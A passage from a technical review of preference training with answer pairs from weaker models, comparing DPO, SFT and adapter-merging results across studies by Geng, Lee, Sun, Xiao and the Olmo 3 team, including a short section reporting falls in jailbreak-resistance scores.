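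These results are suggestive, but the test sets had only about 60 questions each, and the one for the commonsense task had 38. The main results include neither SFT on the chosen answers nor a run with the labels reversed. On two related tasks outside the training data, average accuracy rose by 0.2 points. Correct answers helped far more where the student could learn from them. On the puzzles with three blanks, training on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer raised accuracy from 55.5% to 80.5%, while the best result with wrong answers alone was 62.7%.

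Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, did without pairs for the larger model. They first gave a small model ordinary preference training and compared its probabilities before and after. Then they trained a larger model to shift its own probabilities in the same direction. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ of length $|y|$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

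where $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ are the two versions of the small model. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the larger model should follow them. At 0.1, the value in one of their dialogue tests, the target is ten times the small model's own shift in log-probability. A student that fits this target perfectly has the probabilities

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

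This is the formula Pan and colleagues derived for the end point of DPO, with the trained small model as the chosen generator and the untrained one as the rejected generator. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested roughly what the formula predicts when both generators are much smaller than the student. The win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 39.7% to 49.6% on Arena-Hard, where a judge scores answers to difficult user requests. However, the small model had learned its preferences from UltraFeedback, which includes answers by GPT-4, so some of the answers behind those preferences were strong.

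### Controlled tests

Geng and colleagues built on both of these language-model papers and added comparisons that can rule out other explanations: SFT on the same chosen answers, pairs in reverse order, and pairs with no gap. The scores below are averages over eight standard benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives the number of bold section headings.

| Chosen over rejected | Student | Before | DPO | DPO, order reversed | SFT on chosen |
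|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, stronger models removed | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 59.0 | – | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback, stronger models removed | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 64.5 | – | 56.1 |
| Student's own answers over a smaller model's | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| Three headings over two | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.9 | 81.1 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The UltraFeedback test shows the contrast with imitation most clearly. DPO raised the 8B student's overall score slightly, while SFT on the same chosen answers lowered it by almost eight points. The student's score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 78.2 to 81.1 under DPO but fell to 59.9 under SFT.

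The chosen answers in this test were weak on average, but many were probably as good as the student's own, and some were better. Geng and colleagues removed every model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091, only 12 points below the 3B student and 85 below the 8B one. At those ratings, it would win about 48% of its comparisons with the smaller student and 38% with the larger. For each prompt, the chosen answer was also the one that GPT-4 had scored highest among the remaining models' answers.

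The test with headings avoids this doubt because Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of headings and fixed that number in every answer. The jump to 81.1 headings depended on the chosen answer having more headings than the rejected one. When the chosen answer had two headings and the rejected one had three, the student almost stopped writing headings. When both had three, it wrote 6.1, almost as many as before training, so training on pairs does not by itself produce more headings.

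To control the answers and also measure real quality, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer its own answers to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The chosen answers therefore couldn't be better than what the model already wrote. Won and colleagues studied a similar case, in which the chosen answers come from the reference model and all the new information is in the rejected ones.

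The average rose by 0.4 points. The largest gain was 1.8 points on IFEval, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, fell by 1.3. Geng and colleagues tuned the training settings only on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, so they did not pick the settings that happened to do best on the other seven benchmarks. Even so, a gain of 0.4 points in a single reported run is weak evidence. The 1.1-point difference between the two orders is stronger evidence, since the same answers took the student to 64.3 in one order and 63.2 in the other. Theory would suggest a fall in the reversed run, because preferring another model's answers to the student's own is close to imitating that model.

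### A full post-training run

Geng and colleagues also tested whether pairs written by weak models could replace the preference data in Tülu 3, an open recipe whose results were among the best for models of its size. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through SFT but not preference training. In the original recipe, this model is trained on about 271,000 pairs. Models with up to 72 billion parameters write many of the answers, and GPT-4o scores them. The replacement data used the same prompts with duplicates removed, which left 264,806 prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct wrote every rejected one. On GPT-4o's scale from 1 to 5, the chosen answers averaged 3.98, compared with 4.44 in the original data.

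The student's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the original data. These two results are best read as a tie, because Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and dataset sizes for their own data and reported the best of five random seeds. The Tülu 3 team had also picked its best seed, but a search like Geng and colleagues' can easily produce a lead of 0.4 points. It would not easily produce the six-point gain over the untrained student. With other weak pairs, the student reached 61.1 (Llama 3.2 3B over 1B) and 59.3 (Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B). SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, reached 62.4 on the best pairs, so the effect does not depend on DPO.

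These gains are much larger than those in the controlled tests. Part of the reason may be that the Llama Instruct students had already had preference training, while this student had not. A first round of preference training can improve a model more than a later round, whatever data it uses.

### Where the gain came from

Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on the eleven benchmarks, about the same as the student's 57.2, so Geng and colleagues treat it as no stronger than the student. But the two models' scores differ widely on individual benchmarks. The table gives the student's scores before and after training, next to those of the model that wrote the chosen answers.

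| Benchmark | Student before | Qwen 3B | Student after 3B over 1.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Student after 1.5B over 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 59.7 | 67.4 |
| PopQA (facts) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 | 15.4 | 29.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 7.2 | 15.8 |
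| IFEval (instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 44.2 | 72.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 57.6 | 69.4 | 45.9 | 70.8 |
| DROP (reading) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 | 14.1 | 61.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 90.5 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| HumanEval+ (code, stricter) | 79.8 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| Average | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 45.8 | 59.3 |

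The 3B generator is better than the student on seven of the eleven benchmarks, and those seven account for about 85% of the student's total gain. On MATH, where the student gained 11.4 points, the generator scores twice as high as the student. The chosen answers there were not weak, and the student may simply have learned from a model that is better at mathematics. In one pair that Geng and colleagues print, the question is how many of 30 cupcakes remain after everyone in a class gets one. The chosen answer, from the 3B model, is four, which is correct. The rejected answer, from the 1.5B model, leaves out the two adults and gives six. A student could learn as much by copying the chosen answer, without seeing the rejected one.

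This explanation cannot account for some of the gains. On IFEval, the generator scores 7.3 points lower than the student, yet the student gained 7.3 points. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares chat answers, the generator scores somewhat higher than the student did at first, but the student finished with twice the generator's score. On GSM8K, the student also finished above both its own starting score and the generator's score.

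The weaker Qwen pair is a cleaner test, although its headline gain is only 2.1 points. Qwen 2.5 1.5B beats the student only on MATH. On the other ten benchmarks it is equal or worse, often by a wide margin, yet the student still gained about 1.35 points on average across them. The student improved on eight of the ten and got worse on the two coding tests. This is probably the best evidence in the full-scale test that poor chosen answers helped a better model. It also suggests that their effect is smaller than the headline result implies, though with a weaker generator the pairs differ in more than the quality of the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues explored this with 21 Qwen pairings and compared DPO with SFT across the same generators.

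The experiment was repeated on a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Training on pairs in which Qwen 3B answers were chosen over 1.5B answers raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original OLMo 2 preference data. This shows that cheap pairs can replace expensive ones for a second model, which matters in practice. But it is weaker evidence about poor answers than it seems, because the 3B generator scores 57.5 and is clearly stronger than this student, so the chosen answers were not poor by the student's standard.

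### Safety

Geng and colleagues also ran six safety tests on the Tülu students. Three measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and three measure whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick it into answering such requests. The average score fell from 93.2 to 85.5 after training on the weak pairs, in which a Qwen 3B answer was chosen over a 1.5B answer, and to 87.3 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. Almost all of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the weak pairs and to 79.1 with the original data.

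Geng and colleagues suggest that the drop is larger because the chosen answers come from Qwen 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, the source of the rejected answers. Qwen 3B scores 57.6 on these tests and Qwen 1.5B scores 71.1. A larger model is usually better on average, but training on pairs labelled by model size also reinforces whatever the larger model does worse.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama pair has the opposite gap. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model on all three tests, but the student trained on this pair got worse on all three, and its average score fell from 90.1 to 82.0. A difference between two generators only helps if it appears in their answers to the training prompts. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all these datasets share, rarely bring out useful differences in safety. That would also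 fit the decline with the original, strongly supervised data.

### Mathematical reasoning

Other groups have since tried weak pairs on other tasks. Curci and colleagues failed to reproduce the gains, but two others succeeded with models trained for step-by-step reasoning or search.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, compared weak pairs with pairs built from strong, checked answers. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. In the strong pairs, both solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a far more capable model, and the chosen solution had a verified correct answer while the rejected one had a wrong answer. In the weak pairs, the chosen solution came from s1-7B and the rejected one from s1-3B, and neither was checked.

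DPO on each set improved the student by a similar amount. One pass of SFT on the chosen solutions alone improved the student when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse when they came from s1-7B. The gain from DPO on pairs with these weak chosen solutions is therefore harder to explain as imitation.

The tie between weak and strong pairs is less informative. Nemotron-8B was already good at mathematics, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it had little left to gain there. If so, better data could not have helped much. The pairs were also built differently. In the strong pairs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions, which differed mainly in whether the final answer was right. In the weak pairs, two models of different ability wrote the solutions, so they could differ at every step. The strong pairs may have provided a less useful contrast, which offset the benefit of their higher-quality chosen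 solutions.

### Search, and merging several weak sources

The pairs used by Sun and colleagues meet the definition of weak more strictly, since they report that every generator scored below their students. For the student Qwen3-8B, this was also true on the benchmarks closest to the training prompts. None of the generators for mathematics solved more than about 84% of the GSM8K test problems, while Qwen3-8B solved 88.0% before the preference training. It solved 93.4% after training on pairs with chosen answers from DeepSeek-R1 7B and rejected answers from DeepSeek-R1 1.5B (smaller models named after DeepSeek-R1), and its average over four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 77.2. The average rose to 74.7 when the chosen answers came from Qwen3 4B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 1.7B, and to 73.3 when they came from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B.

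The second task was agentic search, in which the model looks up several facts in turn, using each result to decide what to search for next. Sun and colleagues built pairs from four model families on 8,000 MuSiQue questions. The pairs from Search-R1, a family trained to use a search engine, helped most. They raised Qwen3-8B's average over seven benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.7 and its MuSiQue score from 28.9 to 34.7, although none of the models that generated the pairs had scored above about 26 on MuSiQue. The pairs from Llama 3.2 helped least, adding only 0.2 points to the average.

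In this task, DPO reduced the share of the student's outputs in the required format from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues switched to ORPO, which adds an imitation term to the preference loss, and the share returned to 97%. Because ORPO includes imitation, the search gains do not come from comparison alone. As a check, they trained the student by SFT on the chosen answers from Qwen3-4B, and the student then performed worse than it had before training. Imitation therefore does not explain the gain from that pair, but they did not run the check for the other three pairs.

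The main idea of Sun and colleagues is to combine several weak sources. They trained a separate correction for each source and then merged the corrections. When they instead mixed the pairs and trained on them jointly, the average on both tasks was lower than with the best single source. Training on two sources one after the other left the student worse than it was before training.

Each correction is a LoRA adapter. This is a small set of extra weights that changes a large weight matrix by $\Delta W_i=B_iA_i$, where $B_i$ and $A_i$ are thin matrices and the original weights stay frozen. The simplest way to merge adapters is to average the changes. Sun and colleagues instead split each change into three factors by singular value decomposition:

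$$\Delta W_i=U_iS_iV_i^\top$$

The columns of $V_i$ are the input directions to which the adapter responds, the columns of $U_i$ are the output directions it changes, and $S_i$ holds the strengths that link them. Two adapters can describe similar changes in differently rotated coordinates, and averaging their factors would then cancel useful parts. The method therefore rotates each $U_i$ and $V_i$ to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible, and adjusts $S_i$ so that $\Delta W_i$ itself does not change. It then averages each of the three factors over the adapters and multiplies the averages:

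$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}}=\bar U\,\bar S\,\bar V^\top$$

| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning average | Search average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single source | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All sources, trained jointly | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Separate adapters, plain average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Separate adapters, aligned and merged | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Merging scored 2.1 points higher than the best single source on reasoning and 4.3 points higher on search. More training does not explain the search gain. Joint training used the same 30,608 pairs for almost the same number of steps, and extending the best single source to four passes through its data gave only 54.1. Most of the gain on search came from training the adapters separately, since even a plain average of them reached 56.9. On reasoning, the plain average scored below the best source, and merging beat that source only with the rotation.

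The logistic regression theorem suggests one possible reason why merging helps. In the theorem's setting, each pair of teachers moves the student partly in the right direction and partly along the teachers' own errors. If several families share the useful direction but make unrelated errors, averaging their corrections keeps the useful part and shrinks the errors. Sun and colleagues favour a different explanation, that each source teaches a different skill, though both could be true. They compared two of the trained students and their merger on 500 MuSiQue questions. In 88.9% of cases, the student trained on Search-R1 pairs adapted its searches to what it had found, but it verified information in only 5.3%. The student trained on Qwen3 pairs adapted its searches in 14.7% of cases and verified information in 75.9%. The merged student adapted its searches in 56.7% and verified information in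 61.2%.

Before training, the student verified information in 57.2% of cases, so training on the Search-R1 pairs almost eliminated a good habit while raising the overall score. The higher average hid this loss, as it did with jailbreaks.

When Sun and colleagues retrained the adapters with three random seeds, the merged students' MuSiQue scores varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points. That is less than the 5.8 points gained from Search-R1 but more than the 1.3 points lost with the ZeroSearch pairs, so this apparent counterexample to the strong claim could be due to chance. However, they mention a similar failure with another family, SSRL, which makes chance a less likely explanation for both.

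They also report that a second student, Tülu3-8B, improved from 69.3 to 77.0 on reasoning and from 48.7 to 56.2 on search after merging. But they report a MATH score of 78.2 for this student before any training, whereas Geng and colleagues measured 42.6 for the official Tülu 3 model after preference training. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, the test or the scoring, but a gap of more than 35 points is hard to explain that way. The Qwen3-8B results are safer evidence until the discrepancy is resolved.

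## How large the quality gap must be and what it must contain

In the search experiments by Sun and colleagues, the gain in Qwen3-8B's average score depended on which model family the training pairs came from, ranging from 0.2 points with the Llama 3.2 pairs to 3.0 with the Search-R1 pairs. The size of the quality gap doesn't explain this spread, because in every family the larger model's share of correct answers was 14 to 16 percentage points higher than the smaller model's. Chance and the differing strength of the chosen answers may account for part of the spread. The rest probably depends on what exactly the larger model in each family does better, which a count of correct answers doesn't show.

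### Gaps between generators and gaps within pairs

Lee and colleagues distinguish two measures of the gap. The generator-level delta is the difference in ability between the two models that write the answers, for example in their benchmark scores or average grades from a judge. The sample-level delta is the difference in quality between the two answers in a single pair, and measuring it requires a judge, a reward model or an answer key.

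The quality gap between two models' answers can vary greatly from one question to the next, even if one model is better on average. Both may give the same correct answer to an easy question. On a harder one, only the larger model may find the method, and on a third the larger model may make a mistake that the smaller one avoids. In the mathematics pairs of Sun and colleagues, the larger models were correct about 7 percentage points more often than the smaller ones. The reported figures imply that roughly 14% of the pairs had a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, and 7% had the reverse.

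The DPO loss uses a pair's label only to identify the preferred answer, so a chosen answer that is slightly better than the rejected one counts as much as one that is far better. The average gap can still matter because it affects how many pairs are in the right order. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 5, and the difference in grade follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The chosen answer is then the better one in 54% of pairs if the average gap is 0.1 points, 71% if it is 0.55 and 84% if it is one point. A wide gap also means that more of the difference between the two answers comes from quality rather than accidents of wording.

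### Twenty-one pairings of seven models

To find out how the gain depends on the quality gap, Geng and colleagues used the seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They made one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, with the larger model's answers as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. The prompts came from Tülu 3. The student was again Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and it was scored by its average on the same eleven benchmarks. GPT-4o graded 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and these grades gave the average gap for each dataset.

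The student's score rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Nearly all the datasets with larger gaps worked about equally well, including the pairs in which Qwen 3B answers were chosen over 1.5B answers. Since the 3B answers averaged 3.98, the 1.5B answers must have averaged less than about 3.4. The original Tülu 3 data follows the same curve, although its developers built it very differently, and its gap also exceeds 0.55. This helps explain why the weak pairs and the original data led to almost the same score.

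The dataset that paired chosen answers from the 1.5B model with rejected answers from the 0.5B model did worse than expected from its quality gap. Geng and colleagues suspect that the chosen answers were too far below the student's own level. If so, a sufficient gap is only one of the conditions for success.

The value of 0.55 should not be applied to other experiments, because it depends on how GPT-4o spreads its grades, on these prompts and on this student. The 21 results are also less independent than they look, because each model appears in six datasets. The smallest gaps are probably between the largest models, whose answers all score near the top of the five-point scale, so when the gap is small, both answers tend to be strong.

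One comparison in the study avoids this last problem by using the same chosen answers, from the 72B model, each time. The student's score fell when the rejected answers came from the 32B or 14B model, but rose when they came from any of the four smaller models. The rejected answers must account for this difference, so the comparison is more direct evidence that the gap matters than the curve through all 21 points.

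A larger share of correctly ordered pairs could explain why the score rises at first, but not why it stops rising at a gap of 0.55, because the share keeps growing well beyond that point. More likely, the student had by then learned most of what it could from these prompts.

### Widening the gap with a stronger chosen generator

A gap can widen because the rejected answers get worse or because the chosen answers get better. Lee and colleagues tested the second case with reasoning models. In every dataset, s1-3B wrote the rejected solutions to about 16,500 mathematics problems, while the chosen solutions came from six models of increasing strength. The model being trained, Nemotron-8B, was also one of those six.

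GPT-OSS-120b graded the reasoning in each solution from 1 to 5 on several aspects. The table shows the average gap on two of these aspects, alongside the chosen generator's scores on TheoremQA (university-level theorems) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Lee and colleagues give no LiveCodeBench score for s1-32B.

| Chosen generator (rejected: s1-3B) | Gap in step coherence | Gap in computational precision | Generator on TheoremQA | Generator on LiveCodeBench |
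|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 0.85 | 51.4 | 4.8 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.39 | 58.6 | 7.9 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.56 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Nemotron-8B (the student) | 2.01 | 1.71 | 55.6 | 12.1 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.67 | 65.9 | – |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.69 | 63.2 | 27.7 |

The student's mathematics scores hardly depended on which model wrote the chosen solutions, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Its science and programming scores rose with the strength of that model. The reason may again be that the student had little left to gain in mathematics. The mathematics result also fits the plateau in the Qwen study, if all six quality gaps were already wide enough to reach it.

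They attribute the gains in science and programming to the wider gap in reasoning quality. But the rejected generator is fixed, so a wider gap always comes with an improvement in the chosen solutions, and the experiment cannot show which one caused the gains. The judged gaps also stop growing well before the generators stop improving. Between Nemotron-8B and Nemotron-49B, the gap in step coherence widens by only 0.07 points, while the generator's own programming score more than doubles. If the student's programming score kept rising over this range, the improvement in the chosen solutions would explain it more easily than a wider gap. A cleaner test would keep Nemotron-49B as the chosen generator and use a weaker rejected generator, as the 72B comparison does for Qwen.

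### Does the chosen solution have to be correct?

For a mathematics problem, the most obvious gap is between a right and a wrong final answer. To test whether student models learn from this gap, Lee and colleagues had one model, Nemotron-4B, write all the solutions. They built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, one for each way of pairing a correct or incorrect chosen solution with a correct or incorrect rejected one, and trained Nemotron-8B on each with DPO. The science column averages scores on TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects.

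| Chosen over rejected | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1 | 56.65 |
| Correct over incorrect | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Correct over correct | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.72 |
| Incorrect over incorrect | 71.9 | 57.09 |
| Incorrect over correct | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.63 |

All four datasets improved the mathematics score. Choosing correct solutions over incorrect ones worked best, as expected, but even choosing incorrect solutions over correct ones helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the student learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, since a solution can contain good reasoning and still end in a wrong answer.

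This explanation works for a single pair, but less well for the dataset as a whole. The same model wrote both solutions to each problem, and the ones that ended in a wrong answer should on average contain more faulty reasoning. If so, the chosen solutions in the reversed pairs had worse reasoning on average, as well as wrong final answers. The datasets that paired two correct or two incorrect solutions had no obvious quality gap, unless something besides correctness determined which solution was chosen. Better reasoning in the chosen solutions therefore seems unlikely to explain the gains from all of these datasets.

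Some of the gain may come from DPO training as such, regardless of which solution is marked as chosen. A rough estimate is possible when an experiment includes both orders. Let $b$ be the student's score before training, $f$ its score after training on the pairs in the intended order, and $r$ its score after training on them in reverse. If reversing the order simply reverses the effect of the gap, then

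$$\text{effect of the order}=\frac{f-r}{2},\qquad \text{effect of training in either order}=\frac{f+r}{2}-b$$

| Experiment | $b$ | $f$ | $r$ | Effect of the order | Effect in either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, mathematics | 71.1 | 73.0 | 71.9 to 73.0 | at most 0.55 | at least 1.35 |
| Lee and colleagues, science | 56.65 | 57.26 | 56.63 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Geng and colleagues, own answers over a smaller model's | 63.9 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

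In the mathematics test, at least 1.35 of the 1.9 points gained by preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones would therefore not depend on the order. But in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, the order accounts for the whole gain. The two effects may not be exactly symmetrical, because the reversed run also pulled the student towards another model's answers, but the contrast is large.

DPO might raise the mathematics score in either order by changing how long the student reasons or how consistently it settles on its most likely answer. Model selection could also contribute, because Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing version from each training run, and the best of several versions usually scores higher than a typical one by luck alone. If scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five equally good versions would score about 0.6 points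 above their average. That is most of the 0.8 points gained with incorrect over incorrect solutions. A run on the same pairs with labels assigned at random would show how much improvement remains without any quality gap.

The science scores, by contrast, rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points when the rejected solution was wrong and by less than 0.1 when it was right, whichever kind of solution was chosen. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid bad reasoning carries over to other subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions. The differences are small enough to be chance. If they are real, transfer depends mostly on the rejected solution containing a mistake.

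### Five kinds of reasoning quality

The judge graded each solution on five aspects, and Lee and colleagues averaged five gradings for each. Factuality means using the values and conditions given in the problem. Strategy coherence means that the plan suits the problem, and step coherence means that each step follows from the one before. Computational precision means avoiding errors in arithmetic and algebra. Signal-to-noise is the share of the solution that helps solve the problem rather than repeating or digressing.

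The pen question shows why it helps to score factuality and computational precision separately. The answer that gives £8 and £3 change gets the last subtraction wrong, so it loses marks for computational precision. The answer that multiplies twelve by £2 has correct arithmetic but ignores the offer of three pens for £2, so it loses marks for factuality. If the first is the chosen answer, the quality gap favours the chosen answer on factuality but the rejected answer on computational precision.

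For each aspect, Lee and colleagues then took the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gap and trained a new student on each selection. They drew these from the full set of 16,500 pairs, in which s1-32B wrote the chosen solutions and s1-3B the rejected ones. On hard mathematics problems, training on the full set raised the student's accuracy from about 56.4% to 60%. The selections of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that result, and the best selection of 1,000 gained 2.3 points, almost two thirds of the full improvement. On science, the best selection of 1,000 gained about 0.8 points.

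A developer could therefore train on far fewer pairs. But the result doesn't show that pairs with large gaps are more useful for training than other pairs, because Lee and colleagues report no comparison with 5,000 pairs picked at random. If 5,000 random pairs did as well, the result would only mean that 16,500 pairs were more than this student needed. Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps would be an even more informative comparison.

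Lee and colleagues report that step coherence was the most reliable aspect to select by. But it is hard to credit step coherence in particular, because a solution that is good in one respect is often good in others. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gap in step coherence, 87% were also among the 1,000 with the largest gap in strategy coherence. Two students trained on such similar data should perform about equally well, whichever aspect matters more. Factuality and signal-to-noise are easier to tell apart, since their top 1,000 pairs had only 28% in common.

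### Rejected answers that are too bad

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that widening the gap by pairing the best answer with the worst works with a few answers per prompt but not with hundreds. The researchers had a student model write up to 400 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used DPO to train the student on the best and worst. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five answers per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

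To see which answers caused the decline, Xiao and colleagues computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the answer scores for each prompt. They then picked the answers with scores nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, along with the best and the worst answers. These seven answers can be paired in 21 ways. The main experiment used 200 answers per prompt and trained four students on each pairing, for 84 runs in all. A further experiment tested some of the pairings with 400 answers per prompt. The table shows that experiment's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the best answer was always the chosen one. Before training, this student had a win rate of about 24%.

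| Rejected answer (chosen: best of 400) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 |

As in the Qwen study, the win rate rises steeply while the gap is small and then levels off, but here it falls by seven points when the gap is widest. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the answer two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing it with an answer two standard deviations above the mean worked best in most cases. That is still a wide gap, at four standard deviations, so their results support avoiding extreme answers more than they support keeping the gap small.

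Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. The pairs of best and worst answers gave the lowest training loss, but the students trained on them did not write better answers. They argue mathematically that a very large difference in reward pushes the log-sigmoid in the DPO loss to its flat part, where the gradient is close to zero. But their argument uses the reward model's scores, whereas the DPO loss uses the student's implicit rewards, which start at zero however far apart the answers are in quality.

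A more plausible version of the argument is that the worst of hundreds of answers often has a glaring fault, such as breaking off early or ignoring the question. The student can tell the two answers apart by that fault alone, so the implicit reward for the chosen answer soon far exceeds that for the rejected one. The pair's weight then shrinks, and the student learns little about subtler differences. It also gains little from avoiding a fault that it commits once in 400 attempts. This would explain both the low loss and the poor result, but confirming it would require examining the worst answers.

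In their final recipe, Xiao and colleagues reject the worst of only five random answers and choose the best of a much larger number. The worst of five is a substitute for the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$, although for normally distributed scores it lies on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The substitute still works, probably because rejecting any answer from the mean down to two standard deviations below it gives nearly the same result. With this recipe, the win rate generally kept rising as the number of answers grew from 5 to 200.

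The levelling-off in the Qwen study is compatible with the decline in Xiao and colleagues' study. When a much weaker model writes the rejected answers, most are typical of that model, but the worst of 400 answers is unusual by definition. The student models in Xiao and colleagues' study also wrote all their own training answers and took a chat test, while the Qwen study averaged results from eleven benchmarks.

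### A gap with the wrong content

The gap in the ZeroSearch pairs, which lowered Qwen3-8B's MuSiQue score, may have been large enough but contained nothing useful. ZeroSearch trains models to search using another language model that simulates a search engine and makes the results harder to use as training goes on. The mismatch in difficulty that Sun and colleagues suspect would come from these simulators. Each of the two models would have adapted to its own simulator, so their differences would reflect the simulators more than any skill in searching.

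Search-R1 gives this idea some indirect support. Its models are also specialised for search and come in the same two sizes, 7B and 3B, but its pairs helped more than any others. So neither the size difference nor the specialised training can be the problem by itself. Sun and colleagues also saw a failure with SSRL, in which models train by self-play. However, they report exact-match gaps for the seven sources that worked and none for ZeroSearch. The larger ZeroSearch model may have answered the training questions no better than the smaller one, in which case the pairs would have lacked an ordinary quality gap too. Comparing both models' answers with the known correct ones would settle this.

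Curci and colleagues argue that two generators can also differ mostly in style, which can look like a gap in quality. A difference in model size is therefore only a first guess at a useful gap. A developer can check that guess by comparing the generators' answers to the training prompts and looking at what the better answers do differently.

### How the Olmo 3 team built its pairs

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI ran into the problem of small gaps while developing a family of open language models. For the Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, the team started from the method behind UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, in which a GPT model judges answers from several other models. The team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the set of models that wrote the answers. The new pairs brought no improvement and even gave worse results than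 the older OLMo 2 preference data, although these changes should have made the data better.

The team explains that most of the answering models had become very capable, so the chosen and rejected answers were both good and, on average, differed little in meaningful ways. To restore the contrast, the team included answers from weaker models for every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. It describes these changes as critical to the quality of the data. The deliberately worse rejected answers made the judged pairs useful after better answers and a better judge had failed to help.

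The worst answer from a set of different models is usually an ordinary answer from a weak model, so it is less likely to be an oddity than the worst of hundreds of samples from one model. Taking it therefore conflicts less with the advice of Xiao and colleagues than it might seem to.

The team combined the judged pairs with pairs ordered by model size alone, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The two kinds of pairs brought complementary gains. A smaller set of pairs covered longer conversations that differed only in the last reply, so the quality of earlier replies could not affect which conversation ranked higher. The final dataset used about 260,000 prompts. Training on it with DPO raised the 7B Instruct model's MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 43.3, but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 20.0 to 18.8.

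For the Think models, which reason at length before they answer, the team relied entirely on model size to create the quality gap. The judged method needs a varied set of models, and few with openly visible reasoning were available. Most earlier open reasoning models had no preference training. *Olmo 3* names SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, as an exception and as a precedent for pairing answers from models with different reasoning ability.

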